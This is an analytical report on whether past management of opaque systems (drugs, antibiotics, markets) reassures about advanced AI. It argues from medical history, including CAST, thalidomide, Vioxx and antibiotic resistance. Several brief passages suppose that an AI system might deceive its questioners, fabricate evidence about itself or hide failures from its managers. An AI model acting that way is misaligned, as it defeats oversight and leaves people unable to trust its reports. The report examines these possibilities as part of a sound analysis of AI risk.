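# Has society managed complex systems without understanding them, and does that record reassure about advanced AI?

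## The argument from past success and the terms needed to judge it

A complex system is a system of many interacting parts whose overall behaviour is hard to predict from the parts. Economies, ecosystems and the human body are the usual examples. Governments, fishery managers and doctors intervene in such systems every day with only partial knowledge of how they work, often with good results. Some people worry that nobody, including the engineers, fully understands how the most capable AI systems work. For about a decade, some writers on AI have answered this worry by citing that record to argue that society can manage AI without full understanding too.

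The worry is sharpest for advanced AI, meaning systems that act on their own over long tasks at or above expert human level, including today's strongest models and their successors. Developers train a network of billions of numbers on data instead of writing the system's behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, called this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September 2026 every leading lab had a team whose job was to work out what its own AI was doing. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress tests of whether models stick to their intended goals, wrote that month that such audits were "starting to get really hard".

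Amodei's essay also provides a basis for a reply. A footnote lists economies, human evolution and the development of the brain among the things people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail. If so, AI is one of several systems that people understand only in this limited way.

### How defenders put it

Much of the argument comes from medicine. Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, when the leading theory blamed bad-smelling fumes for contagion and nobody had discovered viruses. Doctors today prescribe tricyclic antidepressants with only hypotheses about why they help. Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, argued from these cases that people have long made and used things no one understands, and that opacity alone is no ground for banning a technology. These cases also suggest that Amodei's "unprecedented" is too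 strong, since a drug is a technology too. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* that doctors routinely prescribe some 4,900 drugs and that "we don't fully know" how most of them work.

Scherer argued that society can live with unexplained drugs because regulators demand thorough testing before sale, and testing would very likely have exposed the hidden dangers. He concluded that AI needs more testing than earlier software had received, although he thought a regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration would be impractical. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) suggests that if doctors may prescribe a drug they cannot explain, they may also rely on an AI that is generally reliable for reasons they cannot explain. Someone must first establish that the AI is generally reliable, and *In humble defence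 of unexplainable black box prediction models* (2025) accordingly bases trust in medical AI on rigorous validation and on studies of how the models affect actual decisions.

A second group of these arguments starts from how little we can see of other people's reasoning. The investor Vijay Pande, in an essay on medical AI for *The New York Times*, imagines a patient asking a doctor how she reached a diagnosis. The doctor could name some of the data, but much of her reasoning would be hunch and half-remembered experience that she could not explain. Pande adds that people routinely make choices about things they only partly understand, often with good results, and gives economic policy and weather forecasts as examples. He too leaves room for oversight. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar point more briefly, as reported in Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how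 AI works*. He said that nobody understands a brain neuron by neuron, yet we know that a person can follow rules.

Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School in *How can you trust AI*, agree that opacity is "nothing new" and recommend treating an AI as one treats a person, by cross-examining it and checking its consistency over time. They acknowledge that the comparison weakens because people share an evolutionary history and a kind of mind, which gives them some basis for guessing one another's reasons. They also acknowledge that a system that passes every check for coherence may still be trying to deceive its questioner.

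The boldest version of the argument draws on markets. *Of course we don't know what the AI algorithms do*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather and process enough information in time to run an economy. Markets coordinate people without anyone needing to understand the whole economy. The institute applies the same reasoning to algorithms, arguing that we use them because the world is too complex to understand in detail, so a demand to inspect each one defeats the purpose. It concludes that we should get on with things. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, by the policy writer Dean W. Ball, develops the idea more carefully. Ball classes neural networks with markets, evolution and brains as "emergent orders", organised systems that nobody designed, and expects that people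 will never fully explain them.

This explains well why useful systems tend to be opaque, but it gives little reason to think opaque systems are safe. Bloomberg Law's *What Markets Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens by describing the US stock market, without naming it at first, as a powerful, inscrutable system that critics fear nobody can control. The description includes the words "sometimes, destructive". *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, makes the Hayekian point that nobody would need markets if they were predictable. It still sorts the uses of opaque systems into four contexts, ranging from those where opacity is completely acceptable to those where it is unacceptable.

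Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, gives the clearest recent statement of the argument as it applies to advanced AI in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025). He is responding to the claim that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system they do not understand. Barak replies that "we already align complex systems", including corporations and software, by holding them to specifications, regulations and contracts. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue similarly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that safety researchers can make progress without tracing every circuit in a model, just as meteorologists work without tracing every molecule in the atmosphere.

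Barak's first thesis is that AI safety will not solve itself, and Hendrycks and Hiscott want to redirect safety research, not wind it down. Almost everyone who supplies the premises of the reassuring argument declines to draw its conclusion. Only the Adam Smith Institute draws it, and it was writing about algorithms in general rather than systems that act on their own for days.

### The argument in steps

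Assembled from these sources and put at full strength, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Society managed certain complex systems without understanding them.
2. The management succeeded.
3. Advanced AI resembles those systems in the respects that explain the success.
4. So the lack of understanding is no special reason for alarm about advanced AI.

The word "special" matters in the last line. The argument would remove only one ground for fear, so someone can accept it and still fear AI because of what criminals or governments might do with it.

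Steps 1 and 2 are historical claims, which this report tests against five histories: drugs that work by unknown mechanisms, antibiotics and the bacteria that adapt to them, economies with their central banks and automated markets, the northern cod fishery, and the ozone layer. Defenders tend to pick the cases that went well, but a fair count has to include the cod stock, which collapsed. Step 2 also raises the question of how much a record without catastrophe can prove, and the economist Tyler Cowen's version of the argument depends on the answer.

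Step 3 is harder because it requires answering two questions. The first is under what conditions trial and error worked in the past. Trial and error here means acting, watching for harm and correcting the action without first knowing the mechanism. The second is whether AI meets those conditions, which depends on whether testing can replace understanding, whether people can notice and undo AI errors in time, and what changes when the managed system can plan. How much of step 4 holds depends on the answers.

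Much of the dispute over step 3 is about the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* groups large language models (the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots and agents) with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, as ways of reducing a complex world to usable summaries. It says that seeing these models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error. Readers who accept that will find the history of markets a natural guide, while those who think an AI agent is closer to an employee or a rival will look to other cases.

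AI resembles a drug in that a company can test it before sale, a market in that it is opaque, and a person in that it pursues tasks. These general likenesses cannot settle whether past success carries over to AI, so step 3 refers only to the respects that explain the success. Opacity cannot be one of them, because the systems that people managed badly were also opaque.

### Understanding relative to a question

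Whether the claim "nobody understands the economy" is true depends on what "understands" means. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier gives a usable definition in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the August 2026 Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers. An agent understands a phenomenon, relative to a question, if it has an account whose answer to that question would stay the same however much correct detail about deeper mechanisms was added.

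Brunnermeier also gives the definition in symbols. A question fixes what one wants to know, *a*; the set of interventions *I* under which the answer must hold; and a tolerance *ε*, the largest difference that does not matter. An account *M* amounts to understanding if, for every correct refinement *M′* of it and every intervention *i* in *I*,

|*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M′*, *i*)| ≤ *ε*.

Brunnermeier's example is aspirin. It went on sale in 1899, and doctors learned its effects from clinical observation and statistics. The pharmacologist John Vane gave a deeper account of how it works only in 1971, and Brunnermeier says this did not change how doctors prescribed it. So for the question of whether a tablet will ease an adult's headache, society understood aspirin for seventy years without knowing the mechanism. An understanding that answers this question correctly may still give the wrong answer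 about whether the same tablet is safe for a child with influenza.

The set of interventions is the part people most easily overlook. An economic model can forecast well while policy stays the same, then fail once the central bank changes policy, because people respond to the change. Its users understood what would happen under the existing policy but not what would happen under a new one, though the two questions sound similar.

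This definition exposes an ambiguity in step 1. If understanding means knowing the full mechanism, then society has never understood the body or the economy, and step 1 is true but fairly trivial. In Brunnermeier's sense, however, doctors did understand aspirin for the purposes they used it for, so cases like aspirin are not examples of success without understanding. They support a narrower claim, that society does well when it has reliable answers to the questions its decisions depend on, even if it does not know the underlying mechanism. For AI, the question is then whether anyone has such answers, for example about what an agent will do with tools it has never had before.

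Brunnermeier points out that evidence can refute a claim to understanding, when a deeper discovery overturns the answer, but can never finally certify one. A doctor in 1950 could not prove that the mechanism of aspirin, once found, would leave prescriptions unchanged. But the doctor could rely on fifty years of use and on a substance that stayed the same. Aspirin does not, in Brunnermeier's words, "adapt, strategize, or fabricate evidence about itself".

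### Slow harm and slow signals

People often say that society can handle a complex system if feedback is slow, and about as often say that it cannot. Both claims can be true because "slow feedback" can mean two different things.

The pace of harm is how fast an uncorrected error grows. Slow harm gives a manager more time to act, just as a bath that fills slowly leaves plenty of time to turn off the tap. The speed of the error signal is how quickly an observable sign shows that something is going wrong. In a shower where the water takes a minute to respond, the bather keeps turning the handle and gets scalded. A slow signal lengthens the correction delay, which is the total time needed to notice an error, decide on a response and make it take effect.

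The damage from an error depends on how fast the harm grows relative to how long correction takes. If harm doubles every *T* months and correction takes *D* months, the harm grows by a factor of 2 to the power *D*/*T* before the correction takes effect. With a two-year delay, harm that doubles yearly grows by a factor of four, which is bad but bearable in many settings. Over the same delay, harm that doubles monthly would grow by a factor of about 17 million, though in practice there would be nothing left to damage before it grew that much. The outcomes can differ this much even if the managers in both cases are equally ignorant and equally diligent.

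When harm is slow, the signs of it are often slow to appear too. An error that grows a little each year gives the manager time to correct it, but it is also easy to mistake for ordinary variation, so the manager may not use that time.

Aviation had the advantage that crashes are impossible to miss and each destroys a single aircraft. Even so, Barak notes in Windows on Theory that it took fifty years to cut the rate of passenger deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of about a hundred. He writes of AI that "We don't have 50 years", and he expects its progress to outpace the institutions that have to adapt to it. Others, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubt that the pace will be so fast. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread gradually through the economy.

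### What an error leaves behind, and what answers back

An error is reversible if society can bear the burden of undoing it and can do so soon enough to matter to the people affected. The loss of a forest that takes three centuries to grow back is irreversible by this definition, because the people who lived off the forest will be dead before it recovers. Reversing an action also may not reverse its effects. A regulator can withdraw a harmful drug in a day, but the withdrawal does not help the patients the drug has already injured.

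An adaptive system changes in response to attempts to manage it, with or without foresight. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic are adaptive, though no bacterium intends anything. A strategic system also models its managers and plans around what they will do. A bank that studies the rules so that it can move its risks just outside their scope is strategic. Adaptation can make an old remedy stop working, but the failure usually shows, which gives managers an error signal. A strategic system may have reason to hide the failure, and Chater and Myers's warning about a coherent deceiver concerns this possibility.

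With these terms, one can put the same three questions to every case of management without full understanding.

- What was not known? The answer has to name a question, since "the economy" or "the body" is too broad for anyone to understand or fail to understand.
- What stood in for that knowledge? It might be clinical trials, a safety margin, a long run of similar cases, or luck.
- What did an error cost, and did anyone undo it?

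Doctors prescribed aspirin without knowing how it worked. They relied instead on clinical observation, statistics, and institutions that people had reason to trust. An error harmed one patient at a time, and a doctor who noticed trouble could stop the tablets, though that could not always repair the injury.

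## Drugs that work by unknown mechanisms

Medicine offers the strongest evidence for the argument. Doctors gave aspirin for seventy years before Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, compounds that promote pain and inflammation. General anaesthetics and lithium are even better examples, because doctors use both every day and nobody has fully explained how either works.

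In 1846 a surgeon in Boston operated in public on a patient made unresponsive by inhaled ether. Most general anaesthetics in use today are chemical relatives of ether. In the 2000s, Perkins explained in *How does anesthesia work?* why their mechanism was so hard to find. They bind so weakly that they often work only at concentrations more than a thousand times those of a typical drug. At those concentrations they interact with many proteins in nerve cells, and researchers struggle to tell which ones matter. It was also unclear whether the drugs act on the proteins directly or on the fatty membrane around them.

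Anaesthesia still became much safer. *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) pooled 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics. Deaths due to the anaesthetic alone fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 52 in the 1970s and 1980s, and to 34 in the 1990s and 2000s, even though surgical patients were getting sicker. The rate fell only in richer countries. In poorer ones it was 101 per million in the 1970s and 1980s and 141 in the next two decades.

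The molecular mechanism was equally unknown in both groups of countries, so something else must explain the difference. Equipment, training and monitoring are the most likely explanations. An anaesthetist watches the patient's breathing and circulation throughout the operation and can change the dose at once, so problems can be corrected about as quickly as anywhere in medicine.

Lithium came into psychiatry largely by luck. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade, while pursuing a mistaken theory about toxins in the urine of manic patients, noticed that lithium salts made guinea pigs placid. He then gave lithium to ten people with mania and reported that they improved. The Scientist lists several rival explanations of why it works, involving the brain chemicals glutamate and serotonin, an enzyme called GSK3β, and a protein that researchers at MIT studied in roundworms. "We know enough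 to know how to use it," the psychiatrist Scott Krakower told the magazine. Doctors know, for example, that the poisonous dose is not far above the helpful one, so they measure the lithium in a patient's blood. This lets them detect an overdose without knowing why lithium steadies mood.

### How many drugs lack an explanation

Shah's remark that doctors do not fully know how most drugs work is true if "fully" is taken strictly, but it can suggest that medicine is mostly guesswork. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) began with published estimates that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body on which a drug mainly acts) and that up to 18% had no well-defined mechanism. In a standard database of 1,382 approved drugs, they found 127 with no target listed. They set aside 49 of these,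 such as drugs that do not act through a protein. For the rest, they used software to compare each drug's structure with those of compounds whose targets are known, then searched the literature. Most of the missing targets had already been published, and only 13 drugs remained without one.

The pattern is similar for newer drugs. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2013 and 2023, or about 8%. For the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the figure was 12 of 424, or about 3%.

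Knowing a drug's target falls well short of explaining how the drug works. Chemists can name an enzyme that lithium inhibits, but they cannot say why inhibiting it would calm a manic patient. Such partial knowledge is normal, and drugs about which pharmacologists know nothing are rare. People who cite thousands of unexplained drugs as reassurance about AI are mostly citing drugs that are partly understood, which makes medicine a weaker precedent for managing something that is opaque throughout.

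### How testing stands in for a mechanism

According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, the FDA can approve a drug that is safe and has some efficacy even if its mechanism is unknown, and it is still unclear how the diabetes drug metformin works, decades after its clinical trials began. Regulators do require a series of tests that exposes people to the drug gradually.

Developers test a drug on cells and animals before any person takes it. These tests catch poisons that act on biology the animals share with people, but they can miss harms that depend on differences between species. Thalidomide, a sedative of the 1950s, is the standard example. *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy* reports that mice given 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did not produce young with the typical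 malformations, while 0.5 milligrams per kilogram is enough to cause them in humans.

Small human trials come next, first in a few dozen volunteers and then in up to a few hundred patients. They show what dose people tolerate and which side effects are common, but they include too few people to detect rare harms reliably. If each patient has a probability *p* of some injury, the chance that *n* patients all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A trial of 100 patients with no injuries therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above 3 in 100. Ruling out risks above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 patients with no injuries.

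Large randomised trials can largely substitute for knowing how a drug works. Chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo or an older treatment, so on average the groups are alike in everything else, including things nobody has thought of. If clearly more people die in one group, the drug probably caused the difference, even if nobody can say how. But a trial provides direct evidence only about the outcomes it measures, for the kind of patient it enrols and for as long as it runs. Trials of long-term outcomes need many patients and years of follow-up, and *Getting It Right* describes the resulting pressure to use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that researchers expect to track the outcome patients care about.

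A regulator that must approve drugs can refuse one when the evidence is weak, but it cannot detect a harm that nobody has measured. Two competent regulators can also read the same evidence differently. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Lau and Seifert report that the European agency refused it, partly because nobody had adequately shown that less amyloid meant better health.

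After approval, doctors and patients report suspected side effects to the authorities. These reports reveal some rare harms that no trial was large enough to find, but they are poor at revealing delayed harms or increases in conditions that are already common. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. They also say that about 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious harms that the earlier trials missed, which is a respectable record.

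### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, a plausible mechanism misled heart specialists. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats. Doctors prescribed such drugs to prevent sudden death, but the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* points out that nobody had verified that they prevented it.

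The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describes a first phase in which all patients knew they were taking a drug. Only those who responded to it entered the randomised phase, which gave the theory a very good chance of succeeding. The investigators assigned 1,455 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or placebo, and another 272 to moricizine or placebo.

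The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) stopped its encainide and flecainide arms in April 1989, when 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo (Leefmann, 2021, *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*). The final count, after an average of ten months, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%) (NEJM Journal Watch, *Final report CAST study*). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. The moricizine arm ended early, in 1991, also because of excess deaths.

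The investigators could not explain why the drugs killed people, but they did not need an explanation to stop. This case is about the strongest evidence for the argument, because doctors had relied on partial knowledge of a mechanism when they gave a lethal treatment, and a comparison that took no account of mechanism revealed the mistake.

The years before the trial are less reassuring. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* records that flecainide had been on the US market since 1985. Leefmann draws on a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman, who describes a conference that the FDA and drug companies held to decide what trials should measure before approval. The panel, led by a cardiologist with company support, chose to count extra heartbeats rather than deaths, despite considerable disagreement among the experts there. Holman therefore rejects the usual moral, that statistics beat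 mechanisms. In this account, commercial interests promoted a contested mechanism and also helped choose a test that could not show it was wrong.

In an early trial of an anti-arrhythmic drug, nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo, but nobody published the trial. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* mentions this trial and estimates that such drugs killed about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s, though that figure is very uncertain. When a heart patient dies suddenly, the disease seems to be the cause, so without a placebo group doctors get almost no sign that the drug is doing harm.

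Because nobody knew why flecainide had killed patients in CAST, doctors also had little basis for deciding who else was at risk. The trial enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors then avoided the drug in patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence that it harmed them.

### Harms found after wide use

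The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide over the counter in October 1957. Rodents had tolerated very high doses of it, according to *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018). Doctors soon also gave it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold the drug in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, and that it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children.

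Thalidomide harms an embryo between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation. In the 1950s, the damage stayed hidden until birth, seven or eight months later, and other pregnant women kept taking the drug in the meantime. Two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, independently identified the cause in 1961, and by 1962 most of the world's pharmacies no longer stocked thalidomide. New cases stopped, but the children's injuries were permanent, and up to 40% of the most severely affected died in infancy.

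The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a physician at the FDA, would not approve the drug. Kelsey had seen reports of nerve damage in patients and worried about its effects in pregnancy. Neither she nor anyone else knew the mechanism. Researchers did not identify cereblon, the protein described in *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain of Cereblon Defines the CULT Domain Family*, as a major target of thalidomide until 2010. So even here the protection came from a demand for better evidence. Regulators elsewhere made the same demand only after the disaster, when they began requiring tests in several species.

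The stricter rules still left gaps, as Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows. Regulators approved it in 1999. In a trial called VIGOR, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen, and 0.5% of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* explains that VIGOR had no placebo group and that its investigators suggested naproxen might be protecting the heart. As with the arrhythmia drugs, a plausible mechanism was misleading, this time because it made a sign of harm look harmless. The FDA had the results in June 2000. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* dates the warning on the label to April 2002 and Merck's withdrawal of the drug to September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found the same danger.

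More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx by then. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply that number by the 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients in the later trial and get a potential 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events. That estimate is probably too high, because many people took the drug only briefly, and the same researchers found a clear increase in risk only after more than three months of continuous use.

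Their finding about delay is more solid. They used British family doctors' records to compare patients' use of Vioxx in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier periods. A statistically significant link appears in data from the drug's first two years on sale, which ended more than three years before the withdrawal. They had the advantage of knowing what to look for, though regulators already had a strong hint from VIGOR.

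Thalidomide caused injuries so unusual that individual doctors could spot the pattern. Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are already common among older people with arthritis, so no single doctor could have told which ones were due to the drug. A drug that modestly increases a common illness can injure more people before anyone notices than one that causes a rare and conspicuous defect.

### Intellectual debt

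Testing drugs one at a time also reveals little about what happens when people take several. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, uses the term "intellectual debt" for answers that people use before they know why those answers work. As with a loan, the benefit comes at once and the problems come later. Zittrain thinks it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody can explain it, but he worries about what happens as such debts accumulate and their effects combine.

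The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of drugs. With *n* drugs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 583 new drugs in Lau and Seifert's count make 169,653 pairs, not counting older drugs or combinations of three. Nobody can run a trial on each. Zittrain says many interactions are discovered only after the drugs are on sale and patients have been harmed. Most pairs are harmless, so the count exaggerates the danger. Still, explanations help, because a pharmacologist who knows which liver enzyme breaks down each drug can use that one fact per drug to predict many of the bad combinations.

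Zittrain expects machine learning to spread this kind of debt well beyond medicine, as models come to rely on one another's output. Even simple programs can combine badly. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers were using programs to price the same used biology textbook. One program set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each rule made some commercial sense, but together they raised the price by about 27% a round, until the cheaper copy cost more than $1.7 million. Testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem. Zittrain proposes keeping a record of where society relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which explanations to look for first.

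### Why ignorance about aspirin did so little harm

According to Brunnermeier, people could use aspirin safely because the drug did not change and they could trust institutions to check it. Brunnermeier considers such trust justified when someone understands each part of the relevant knowledge and institutions can evaluate performance, detect deviations and impose consequences.

A drug trial is informative because the drug acts the same way during the trial and afterwards. CAST would have been worthless if flecainide could have been safe while the investigators were counting deaths and dangerous afterwards. Brunnermeier concludes that an unexplained mechanism is tolerable until adaptive or strategic behaviour invalidates what people have learned from watching outcomes.

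Even aspirin did some harm because its risks were not fully known. US health authorities began warning only around 1980, after some eighty years of use, that it was linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from influenza or chickenpox. Vane's discovery of aspirin's mechanism years earlier had not prompted the warning. But because aspirin itself did not change, the warning stayed valid, and cases fell sharply as parents stopped giving it to sick children.

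Trust has been less reliable than stability. Flecainide and Vioxx were as stable as aspirin, but people still took years to act on the danger because experts chose the wrong endpoint, researchers left a trial unpublished, or a company's investigators explained away a bad result. The people who sell a drug can distort the evidence about it, even though the drug itself cannot fabricate any. Whatever the drug acts on must also be stable. An antibiotic tablet is as stable as an aspirin, but the bacteria it targets can evolve, so a trial result that was correct in one decade may be wrong in the next.

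## Antibiotics and the bacteria that adapt to them

Bacteria adapt when people use antibiotics. They do this without foresight, so the history of these drugs shows what adaptation alone does to a treatment that worked very well at first.

*The future of antibiotics* conservatively estimates that the drugs cut the chance of dying by 25 percentage points for pneumonia caught outside hospital, 60 for infections of the brain and its membranes, and 75 for endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. According to *Small-Molecule Antibiotic Drug Development*, infections that were probably bacterial caused about a third of all deaths in the United States and Britain in 1901 and about 5% by 1990, although better sanitation and living standards also contributed to the decline.

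### How resistance spreads

When bacteria divide, they occasionally miscopy their DNA, and a few of these errors happen to protect the cell from a drug. Bacteria can also pick up resistance genes from one another, often on plasmids, small loops of DNA that pass between cells. A large infection may therefore contain some resistant bacteria before the patient takes the first dose. Treatment then leads to natural selection, because the drug kills the susceptible bacteria while the resistant ones survive, multiply and sometimes spread to other people.

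Suppose an infection contains 100 million susceptible bacteria and 1,000 resistant ones. Each day the drug reduces the susceptible bacteria by 90%, and the resistant ones double.

| Day | Susceptible | Resistant | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 16,000 | 62% |
| 6 | 100 | 64,000 | 99.8% |
| 17 | 0 | 131,072,000 | 100% |

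For four days the treatment seems to be working very well. The number of bacteria falls by more than 99.9%, and the patient probably feels better. But by day 17 the infection is larger than it was at the start, and the drug no longer affects it. In practice the immune system often destroys the surviving bacteria, which is one reason most courses of antibiotics still cure people.

Researchers saw a slower version of this in the 1940s, when doctors began treating tuberculosis with streptomycin. Marjorie Pyle found that the resistant share of a patient's bacteria could rise from 1 in 88,750 to 1 in 367 within five weeks of treatment (Kerantzas and Jacobs, *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*, 2017). D. A. Mitchison found that resistant bacteria could increase even while the total number of bacteria in a patient's sputum was falling.

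### Fleming's warning

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin in 1928, warned about resistance in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945). He pointed out that researchers could easily make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses too weak to kill them. He worried that people would one day buy penicillin in shops and take too little, and he advised, "If you use penicillin, use enough." In his hypothetical example, a Mr X treats his own sore throat with a small dose, then infects his wife with the resistant bacteria that survive. She develops pneumonia, penicillin fails, and she dies.

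The advice was only partly right. Weak doses do encourage resistance, but the dose in the table above is far from weak and resistant bacteria still take over. The story is more accurate about who is harmed by the mistake, since Mr X gets over his sore throat and somebody else dies. People who misuse antibiotics often see no sign of their mistake, whereas an anaesthetist who gives too much sees the same patient get into trouble within minutes.

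Resistance to penicillin had appeared before the warning. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* reports that researchers found an enzyme that destroys penicillin in the gut bacterium *E. coli* in 1940, and resistance in four strains of *Staphylococcus aureus* from patients in 1942. The drug became widely available only in 1945.

Later classes of antibiotic fared little better. The dates below come from CDC's *About Antibiotic Resistance*, published by the main US public health agency.

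| Class and drug | Released | Resistance identified | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillins: methicillin | 1960 | 1960 | *Staphylococcus aureus* |
| Cephalosporins: cefotaxime | 1980 | 1983 | *E. coli* |
| Macrolides: azithromycin | 1980 | 2011 | *Neisseria gonorrhoeae* |
| Carbapenems: imipenem | 1985 | 1996 | *Klebsiella pneumoniae* |
| Fluoroquinolones: ciprofloxacin | 1987 | 2007 | *Neisseria gonorrhoeae* |
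| Lipopeptides: daptomycin | 2003 | 2004 | *Staphylococcus aureus* |
| Cephalosporin with an enzyme blocker: ceftazidime-avibactam | 2015 | 2015 | *Klebsiella pneumoniae* |

These dates show when somebody first identified a resistant strain, and a drug can remain useful for decades after that. But each row covers only one bacterium, so some of the long gaps are misleading. In Finland, for example, 19% of one common group of streptococci were resistant to erythromycin, another macrolide, by 1993.

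### What doctors had to know to keep up

In the first randomised trial of streptomycin, lung X-rays showed marked improvement in 51% of the patients who received the drug, against 8% of those who had only bed rest. But the bacteria in many patients soon became resistant, so Britain's Medical Research Council ran a second trial that added another drug, para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS). After 120 days, streptomycin resistance had appeared in 70% of patients on streptomycin alone and in at most 9% of those on both drugs.

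Drugs are combined because a bacterium is very unlikely to resist all of them by chance. Kerantzas and Jacobs take the rate of spontaneous resistance to streptomycin as 1 in 100,000 bacteria. A severe case of tuberculosis may involve 10 billion bacteria, so about 100,000 would already be resistant. If resistance to a second drug is equally rare and arises independently, about one bacterium will resist both. With a third drug the expected number falls to 0.00001, so hardly any patient will start treatment with a bacterium that can survive all three. Giving the drugs one after another would lose this advantage, because each would leave a resistant population large enough to contain mutants that resist the next.

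Another trial compared doses of PAS. Five grams a day was enough to treat the disease, but streptomycin resistance appeared in 41% of patients on that dose and 7% of those on 20 grams. If investigators had counted only recoveries, they could have concluded that the smaller dose was just as good.

This required knowing how a population of bacteria changes under treatment, but not how streptomycin kills a bacterium. In Brunnermeier's terms, doctors can rely on the results of a trial to judge whether a drug will cure this patient, but they need an account of selection to judge whether it will still cure patients in ten years.

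### Counting the deaths

Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimate that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance and 4.71 million were associated with it. The first figure is the number of deaths that would have been avoided if every resistant infection had been susceptible to drugs. The second is the number that would have been avoided if the people with resistant infections had had no infection at all.

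Suppose 500 people have susceptible infections and 40 of them die, while another 500 have resistant infections and 60 die. All 60 deaths in the second group are associated with resistance, but only 20 are attributable to it, because 40 people in that group would have died even if their infections had been susceptible.

The researchers drew on 520 million records, including death certificates, hospital discharges and laboratory tests. For each cause of death, they estimated how many deaths involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then estimated what share of those deaths came from each type of infection and each bacterium, how often each bacterium was resistant, and how much resistance raised the risk of dying. They used statistical models to produce estimates for countries that had no data.

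That leaves much room for error. Their data on how often deaths involve sepsis came from only 23 countries, and they assumed that resistance raises the risk of death equally at every age and in every place. The true number of deaths may be higher. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* reports on a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries and found that resistance accounted for a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than such models had estimated.

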